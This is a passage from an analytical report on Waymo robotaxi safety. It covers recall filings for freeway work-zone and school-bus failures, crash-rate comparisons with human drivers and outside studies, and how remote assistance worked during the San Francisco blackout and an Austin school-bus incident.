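| Ramp closures, April 2026 | Cars didn't recognise the signs | Possibly unfamiliar to the software | Ordinary on freeways |
| Coned lanes, May 2026 | Cars put other hazards first, missed the work zone, or both | Wrong priority, possibly unfamiliar layouts | Ordinary on freeways |
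| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Cars didn't properly recognise closures | Possibly unfamiliar layouts | Ordinary, apart from the traffic break |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | The software dropped an instruction when the officer was hidden | Closest to a wrong priority | Occasional, and well known |

These filings describe more than 50 events. The traffic break is the best candidate for a situation that most drivers rarely meet, but it is a police technique that engineers could have listed in advance, along with floods, roadworks, gates and school buses. A situation that people know well can still be unfamiliar to the software. Freeway work zones may have been, since Waymo had offered freeway rides for only five months when the first entries happened, but only Waymo can check that.

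Recall filings probably understate how often new kinds of failure occur. A company files a recall when it can describe a defect that other cars might repeat, so a strange event that never recurs may not appear in the filings. But a single failure can be enough to prompt a recall, as the floodwater and traffic-officer recalls each cite only one event.

These failures seem to share a pattern, in which each rule was sensible on its own but the software ranked them wrongly. In the school-bus case, the instruction not to block a bus overrode the instruction to wait for it. In some of the May entries, avoiding another hazard overrode staying out of the roadworks. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it put clearing the lane ahead of staying still.

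### Why the failures came back

A failure that recurs after a fix could mean that there is a limit to what current methods can do, that the engineering is immature, or that a growing fleet encounters the same situation more often. The evidence differs between school buses and freeways.

The freeway record is the best evidence in the filings for a ceiling. In April, in June and on 6 November, Waymo took steps to keep its cars out of work zones, and each time its cars later drove into another closed lane. The failures changed form, from missed ramp signs to gaps between cones to lanes closed by patrol vehicles, as someone who accepts the ceiling claim would predict. Conflicts between rules could also produce a long tail without any strange objects. A car with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and many more combinations of three. Engineers can rank the rules in the pairs they have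 thought of, but the number of combinations is another form of Koopman's problem.

But the filings cover too short a period to establish a ceiling. Waymo had opened its freeway service only a year before the ban and had suspended it for more than a month of that year. Two rounds of failures are too few to tell whether the entries would level off as engineers improve the software. None of the later recalls described here concerns gates and chains, so at least one type of failure may have stayed fixed, although Waymo claimed only to have made those collisions much less likely.

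Immature engineering explains the first school-bus failure better than a ceiling does. A stopped bus with its arm out is easy to recreate in simulation, and a test of whether the car remained stopped would probably have caught the August regression before release. Waymo found the cause about a month after the first known case and corrected it a few weeks later. It returned to freeways within ten days of starting to install new software, but needed further limits in the autumn. Both cases suggest that Waymo's pre-release tests didn't represent the road well enough. Companies can correct that fault, so it supports the delay claim if they do. If a company kept finding gaps in its tests after every release, it would eventually be hard to tell whether it had reached a ceiling.

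Exposure matters most for school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo executive said the company's cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that means at least 2,000 a week and was also true in the autumn, the 12 citations came from some 14,000 encounters, or about one in 1,200. The true failure rate at stopped buses was probably higher, because citations miss unreported violations and some encounters may involve buses that the cars did not have to stop for. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce a violation every few weeks at that volume.

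NHTSA found that most incidents came after the correction, but the period after it was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction reached every car. Almost a year then passed before the query opened, including perhaps 38 weeks of school. Even if the weekly number of violations had fallen by three-quarters and the fleet had not grown, roughly half of all violations would still have come after the correction. The finding shows that violations continued, but not that the correction achieved little.

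Waymo's defence makes the first months after the November correction look worse. If the violations stopped when the citations did, in March, the later incidents all fell within about 16 weeks of school. If they also outnumber the earlier ones, the weekly rate that winter was more than half the rate before the correction. Since March, at the old rate of about 1.7 citations a week, some 20 weeks of school would have brought more than 30, but Waymo reports none. Most plausibly, the November correction solved part of the problem and later updates solved most of the rest. However, citations depend on someone recording the violation, and NHTSA hasn't published its conclusions.

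An increase in miles driven explains less on the freeways. The cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the June software had cut the rate per mile tenfold, the cars would have had to drive roughly eight times as many freeway miles in the autumn period as in the spring one. The number of vehicles under recall grew by about a sixth between June and November. Opening freeways in Miami and Austin also added miles, and cars may have taken freeways more often, but an eightfold increase seems unlikely.

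That comparison is weaker than it looks because the entries weren't independent. At least 18 of the 24 happened on four days: 19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers differ, and some would notice the closure. A few badly marked closures could therefore change the totals considerably. Accounts of the November filing also list no entries between the return to freeways and 1 October. The June software may have worked for a while, the cars may have driven few freeway miles that summer, or a later update may have brought the problem back.

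The lack of collisions in the autumn is only mildly reassuring. With no collisions in 11 entries, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence, and the true limit is higher because the entries were clustered. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, which is reasonable when workers are standing in the closed lanes.

Waymo's filings give no freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. The 11 entries would be 11 per million miles if the cars drove a million freeway miles in those weeks, but about one per million if they drove ten million. Mileage would still be a crude measure, since most freeway miles contain no closure. Counts of the closed lanes the cars encountered and entered with each software version would be more useful. Eleven entries in 1,000 closures would mean that the June remedy had largely failed, while 11 in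 100,000 would mean that the cars usually stayed out of closed lanes.

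## Crash rates over hundreds of millions of driverless miles

Waymo publishes both crashes and miles for city streets, but not for freeways. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

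### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA has required self-driving companies to file since 2021. It counts a crash if something touched one of its cars in traffic, and it includes injuries to anyone involved, such as a cyclist or someone in another vehicle. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked and those its car may have caused without contact, because police records of human crashes leave them out too.

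Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles such vehicles drive in the same counties. The comparison omits freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them, so these figures exclude the entries into closed lanes that led to California's ban.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while one between a Waymo car and a human driver involves only one Waymo car. Nationally, there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, which matches Liu and Feng's figure, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

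Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo adjusts its injury crash rate for human drivers upward. It makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes. The method goes back to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a Waymo team that analysed the first 7.14 million rider-only miles.

Waymo also adjusts for location because its cars drive mostly in dense districts, where everyone crashes more often. It divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to the human crash rate in cells where its own cars drive more.

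Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Without the adjustment for place as well, it would be about 66%, if that adjustment is still as large as it was in 2024. Both adjustments are reasonable, since Waymo has to report every injury and drives in busier districts. But there is evidence that reporting differs between cities, so a national correction may not fit each one. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

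Waymo's crash figures and the human benchmark both include crashes regardless of fault, so a crash counts even if another driver hits a Waymo car at a red light. The figures therefore measure how often the cars are involved in harm, which depends partly on how well they avoid other people's mistakes.

### What the steady 82% means

Waymo first published this comparison in September 2024. The table's crash counts from December 2025 onwards are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo published.

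| Data to | Rider-only miles | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo against benchmark | Airbag crashes | Injury crashes, Waymo against benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Over 21 million | Not yet compared | 84% fewer | 73% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3 against 38 (92% fewer) | 83% fewer | 122 against 666 (82% fewer) |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3 against 50 (94% fewer) | 82% fewer | 156 against 863 (82% fewer) |
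| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3 against 58 (95% fewer) | 82% fewer | 183 against 1,024 (82% fewer) |

Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes rose from 73% (The Washington Times, 2024) to 82%, but Waymo changed its method in between. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the place adjustment introduced in October 2024 raised the human injury rate used for comparison by 29%, which alone would have turned a 73% reduction into 79%. In the same release, Waymo reclassified six earlier crashes as injury crashes, mostly because someone had reported an injury of unknown severity. The first release implies only about 17 injury crashes, so together the two changes would have left the reduction at about 72%.

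The two changes therefore roughly cancelled out, and most of the rise has another cause. The cars may have improved, but chance could also explain the rise, because with about 23 crashes, the 95% interval for the 2024 reduction runs from about 57% to 82%.

The rise in the serious-injury figure from 92% to 95% is also weak evidence of improvement. Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes stayed at three while the fleet drove another 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, the fleet would have had about a one-in-six chance of driving that distance without another such crash. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until the report arrives.

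Because the totals are cumulative, recent changes have little effect on them. Subtracting the December figures from the June ones leaves about 61 injury crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The human benchmark for the added miles also fell, from 3.9 per million to about 3.6, so Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers barely changed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the benchmark fell by 10% between the two releases and Waymo's rate by 13%, probably because the cars had started driving on quieter streets. Such a shift can lower a company's crash rate by itself, and comparing the rate with a local benchmark guards against mistaking that for safer driving.

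The steady 82% therefore suggests that Waymo kept roughly the same lead over the benchmark as it added streets and cities. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta for the first time in its March data. Its cars there had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, 87% fewer than the benchmark. The interval for that reduction runs from 74% to 95%, so there is no sign that the lead shrank much in a new city.

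The pooled totals would barely show a temporary problem, though. Suppose the faulty software behind the school-bus violations had doubled the rate of injury crashes for the nine weeks it was in wide use. At two million miles a week, it would have caused about 13 extra crashes, and the reduction at the end of 2025 would have been 80% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't publish crash rates for each software version, because smaller samples give less certain results.

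### The crashes that remain

Some types of crash have almost disappeared from Waymo's record, while others are only about half as common as among human drivers.

| Type of injury crash, to June 2026 | Benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle crashing alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
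| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes account for almost half of the 183 injury crashes that remain. In most of them, another driver probably hit Waymo's car, since an independent study found that Waymo's cars were much less likely to rear-end someone than to be rear-ended. Without rear-end crashes, the reduction would be 89%.

Much of the limit on how low Waymo's crash rate can go comes from other people's driving rather than from situations its cars don't understand. Waymo's engineers can make their cars brake more predictably, but they can't stop the driver behind from looking at a phone. If the crash rate stopped falling, that would therefore be weaker evidence than usual that rare failures cap trustworthy autonomy.

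### Outside checks

The finding on rear-end crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the federal crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, which left 736. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

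Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%, though this range doesn't account for misjudgements in reading the reports. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

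The results vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few miles.

The gap in San Francisco matters because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, and the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. For the other four areas combined, Waymo's figures imply a reduction of about 73%. Part of the gap arises because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. California police records often miss these, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, so this can't be the whole explanation unless reporting is worse in San Francisco. IIHS also used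 regional mileage data, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where it drives most.

IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, though not on its choice of benchmark. The data end in 2024, before the school-bus regression and before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading reports by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

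Insurance claims are a different measure of safety because they depend on people seeking compensation. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. It also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo employees co-wrote both studies.

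A Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano also published a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Peer reviewers checked the method, and anyone can download the crash lists and mileage and repeat the calculation. But reviewers can't detect crashes that a company never reported. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that injury crashes are missing, since the law requires it to report them.

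### Average drivers and professional drivers

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. It argues that this is the right comparison for judging how robotaxis change road safety, because these are the drivers on the road now. It also says there are no public data for calculating crash rates for sober drivers, or for taxi drivers across several kinds of crash.

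In New York, though, robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, published in July 2026 by the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, reports that Waymo's cars nationwide are in crashes that kill or seriously injure someone at 1.5 times the rate of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars.

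The finding depends on three crashes in about 220 million Waymo miles. New York's for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles. The interval for the Waymo rate follows from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If μ is the expected number of crashes, the probability of three or fewer is

e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6).

The probability of three or fewer crashes falls to 2.5% when the expected number, μ, rises to 8.77, and the probability of three or more falls to 2.5% when μ drops to 0.62. Dividing both values of μ by the mileage gives a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles, the same interval the Open Plans study reports. The interval for New York's professional drivers is 0.005 to 0.015, which lies within Waymo's.

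If Waymo's true rate were the same as the professionals', it would still have had three or more such crashes about one time in three. Adding the next three months, in which Waymo counted no new serious crash, reduces the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author of the study, told Gothamist that claims in favor of robotaxis are weakly supported because the cars "just haven't driven enough". Her point is fair for a comparison with very safe drivers, but it applies equally to the claim that robotaxis are more dangerous than those drivers.

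The same three crashes are enough to show that Waymo has a lower serious-crash rate than the average driver, if the benchmark for that driver is accurate. With mileage through June 2026, the upper end of the interval for Waymo's rate is one serious crash per 31 million miles, and the benchmark is one per 4.7 million. Waymo's rate is therefore 85% to 99% lower.

An opinion piece in City Journal raises a stronger objection to the New York comparison, that it defines a serious injury differently for the two fleets. The study's citywide figures include injuries such as fractures and concussions, and give about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one. The figures for professional drivers include only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment, and give 16 such crashes for 15 fatal ones. It is hard to believe that taxi drivers almost never injure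 someone seriously without killing them. If professional drivers had the citywide ratio, they would have had about 190 of these crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs. They may not have that ratio, since speeds and types of trip differ, but the mismatch in definitions is large enough to make the 1.5 figure weak evidence.

Injury crashes of any severity are more common, so they allow a better comparison. In the same study, Waymo had 0.71 per million miles and New York's for-hire cars had 2.15. This comparison still mixes cities, and New York's speed limits are lower than those in most places where Waymo drives.

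By March 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, too few to show whether their fatal crash rate differs from that of human drivers. In one, according to Miller (2026), a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist. The Waymos seem not to have been at fault in either crash, but leaving these crashes out would bias the comparison, because human fatal crashes also include many drivers who were not at fault.

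The fleet has driven 220 million miles, close to the 275 million that would have shown parity with human drivers if nobody had died. But there have been two fatal crashes, so the true rate of fatal crashes could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.3 per 100 million miles. The transport writer David Zipper (2026) questions confident claims that robotaxis are already saving lives, and the record on deaths alone can't support those claims. The reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that robotaxis are saving lives, at least compared with average drivers.

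Another objection is that Waymo's cars have no driver to injure and sometimes carry nobody, so fewer people are at risk in each crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This answers most of the objection for injuries overall.

### Tesla and other companies

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars have driven or whether a human was supervising. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and others don't, so IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

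IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, and Cruise said in 2023 that it had driven more than five million miles. Those figures give about ten crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate. But that estimate could be badly wrong, because some of the crashes may have happened during testing with a supervisor in the car, and Cruise's total doesn't include those miles. Zoox, owned by Amazon, had ten police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, and its crash rate is unknown.

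Tesla has released even less that researchers can use. On an earnings call, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (DSHR's Blog, 2026). "Notable" has no agreed definition. Even if it means that nobody was hurt, an average human driver would have about a one-in-four chance of driving that far without an injury crash, based on Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 such crashes per million miles. The blog's author, a critic of Tesla, estimates that its robotaxis, even with a safety driver aboard, crash six times as often as taxis. That estimate is also unreliable, because it is based partly on a 2006 newspaper article about taxi drivers.

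A change in the reporting rules in June 2025 also makes crash totals harder to compare over time. Companies no longer have to report many minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 in damage, but they must still report some, such as when their own car struck another vehicle. Because of this change, Waymo no longer compares its property-damage crashes with a human benchmark.

### Safer on average, worse in places

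Speeding, alcohol, distraction and tiredness cause many human crashes. A self-driving car can avoid most of these crashes and still make mistakes that almost no person would make. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. To cancel out that difference, new kinds of mistake would have to cause an extra injury crash roughly every 320,000 miles.

Suppose instead that Waymo's cars had a strange fault that caused an injury crash every ten million miles. By June 2026, the fault would have added about 27 crashes to the 183, and the reduction would have been just under 80% rather than 82%. A crash like Cruise's in San Francisco would add one crash to the injury total, the same as a bump that left someone with a sore neck.

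Many of the failures in Waymo's recall filings wouldn't appear in crash statistics because they involved no collision. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. A robotaxi could cause a death by delaying an ambulance, and crash statistics wouldn't include it.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that rare failures don't make driverless cars more dangerous overall than the people they replace. It is weaker evidence against the ceiling claim, because the cars had remote assistants available and drove on mapped streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow. The record best fits the bounded-domain claim, because within those limits the cars have far fewer serious crashes than average drivers, though they still make some mistakes that people rarely make.

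Researchers could learn more from the crash record about whether those mistakes are becoming rarer. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes that researchers can match to the federal reports, and IIHS has already read 736 of those reports by hand. Someone could do the same for Waymo's 183 injury crashes and sort them by whether an attentive person would probably have avoided each one. If the avoidable crashes became less common per mile with each year of driving, that would support the delay claim. If their rate stayed flat while other drivers caused most of the remaining crashes, the steady 82% would look more like a ceiling.

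## Remote assistance: how much people still help

Waymo's cars compiled their crash record while able to ask a person for help at any moment. The record mostly reflects the software if staff rarely step in, but if they step in every few minutes, the software may still depend on people in the situations that make up the long tail.

### How a request works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The published replies describe what happens when a vehicle needs help. The first is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a maker of self-driving trucks.

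Waymo's cars send requests to human agents in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when the software could confidently go ahead. Each request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve "a vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. When an agent does answer, usually within seconds, the software compares the advice with what the sensors detect and can accept, delay or reject it. In a video that Waymo cites, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. After answering, the agent takes the next request from any car in the fleet.

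Waymo's remote agents can't steer a car, but the company has one tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team, a senior group that works only in the United States, can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

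Tesla gives its remote staff much more control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it remotely, but they may take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and can't go faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this is rare and avoids waiting for someone to come and move the car. Under California's definitions, a Tesla employee who drives a car this way is a remote driver, while a Waymo agent who answers a question is a remote assistant.

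### What the seven companies told Markey

The table combines the letters with the delays that Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected through follow-up questions and reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the staff.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
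| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 to the staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Change the car's path, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
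| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | At worst 333 |

Only Waymo said how many people it has on duty, about 70 at any time. Around half work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, because those agents haven't passed an American driving test. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks for its American staff.

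The office also worries about delay, citing research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance. A delay of a quarter of a second matters little to an agent who spends several seconds looking at a stationary scene, but it matters more to someone steering. At 10 mph, a car covers about 4.4 feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the only company that allows direct remote driving, didn't give its delay.

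All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo called the rate a trade secret that would show rivals how its engineering was progressing. In the same letter, it argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its cars perform, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. May Mobility argued more convincingly that companies measure help differently, so their figures could mislead. A request to check whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty shouldn't count the same as a request for a path around a crash. But a regulator could solve that by setting a standard definition.

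Two companies described a trend. Waymo wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile but gave no number. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. If other kinds of request had stayed equally common per mile, the total would have fallen more than ninefold. If the total had stayed the same, other kinds would have risen from 10 in every hundred requests to 94. Motional's percentages fit either case, so they show that engineers can nearly eliminate one reason for requests, but not whether new reasons replaced it.

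### An upper limit on Waymo's help

In February 2026, Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty at all times provide about 42.3 million seconds of attention a week (70 × 604,800), or 10.6 seconds per mile over four million miles.

At 12.5 mph, the average speed in the data for Waymo's scaling study, a mile takes 288 seconds. Staff could therefore attend to a car for at most about 3.7% of its driving time, equivalent to one helper for every 27 moving cars. That is too few people to drive a fleet remotely, but if each answer took 20 seconds, they could still answer one request about every two miles.

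The true figure must be lower, because some staff have to be free when a request arrives. Agents also take breaks and do work that isn't about driving, such as checking cabins, talking to the police and arranging towing. After the collision with a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. If agents spent a quarter of their time on requests about driving, the figure would be about 2.6 seconds per mile. The limit covers only remote assistants, and Waymo has separate staff who talk to passengers and crews who collect stranded cars.

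The fleet has since grown to more than 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* in September 2026. The article repeated the staffing figure from earlier in the year, and no newer count of staff appears to be public. Waymo's safety data imply about 3.9 million miles a week between March and June in the five metropolitan areas they cover, close to the February total. If there were still 70 staff, the limit would be about the same.

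In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff stepped in every 2.5 to five miles, and Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 12.5 mph, that is about 6 to 12 seconds of help per mile. Waymo's limit of 10.6 seconds falls within that range, so we can't conclude from its public figures that its cars needed less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023. They probably did, since Waymo's limit is calculated as if every agent were always busy, while Vogt meant his figure to describe actual use. The two companies may also have counted help differently.

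Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, thinks Cruise's frequent use of remote staff should not have been treated as a scandal, because other companies also use them for good reason. He thinks the commercial test is whether remote help costs less than the drivers it replaces. By that standard, one helper for 27 moving cars already looks cheap, although the cars, depots and field crews also cost money.

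### The San Francisco blackout

Many cars can need help at once, which a weekly average doesn't show. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that they should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

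Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The city responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency-call records.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
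| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or send them back to depots |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about self-driving cars |

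Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Some accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. Its spokesperson told KQED, for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. The city's records list at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

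San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One person stayed on for 53 minutes. The city thinks its staff recorded only part of the disruption, because they had more urgent work. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response.

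Waymo had told Markey that its cars usually settle a question before an agent answers, but some of them didn't at the dark signals. Waymo explained to the commission that its cars wait there until an agent responds, so the agent's answer to this kind of request works more like permission than advice.

The number of dark signals alone doesn't seem large enough to have swamped the staff. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request lasting a full minute, the total would have been about 117 hours of work, which 70 people could have finished in under two hours. But Waymo may have had fewer people on duty in December, and only some of them may have had the right certification. Requests also bunched together in the evening, and each waiting car became an obstacle for the cars behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may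 then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is mostly right, since the software recognised the dark signals and had the correct rule for them. But it also determined when cars requested confirmation, which Waymo has since changed. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). A sudden rise in such requests also now triggers an internal alert.

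Engineers removed a cause of requests for help soon after it did harm, which supports the claim that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy. A single dark traffic light is familiar, but it was rare for so many cars to face one at the same time, and testing one car at one junction would not have exposed the problem. Koopman points out that cautious software makes such surges worse, because the more readily a car asks for help, the more staff a company needs in an emergency.

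The repair also addresses only power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the phone network as well as the power, so cars could lose contact with staff just as they reached blocked roads. Waymo says its cars can still find a place to pull over without a connection, but that may be hard in a street full of rubble and fire engines.

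At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026). Since July, California law has required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds, but this doesn't address the queue of waiting cars.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

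Remote assistance came too late in San Francisco. Three weeks later in Austin, it came within moments but was wrong, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still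 investigating and hasn't yet said why the agent got it wrong.

Markey's office used the case to ask whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had played a part. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's connection is faster than from the Philippines, and the bus was stopped with its arms extended, so a slightly delayed image would have shown the same scene.

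The case casts more doubt on the companies' claim that a car will reject bad advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist. But this car had sent a factual question because its software could not answer it confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. It could have given more weight to its own evidence, which had been strong enough to make it stop. Waiting a little longer would have caused only a short delay, whereas driving on risked hitting a child.

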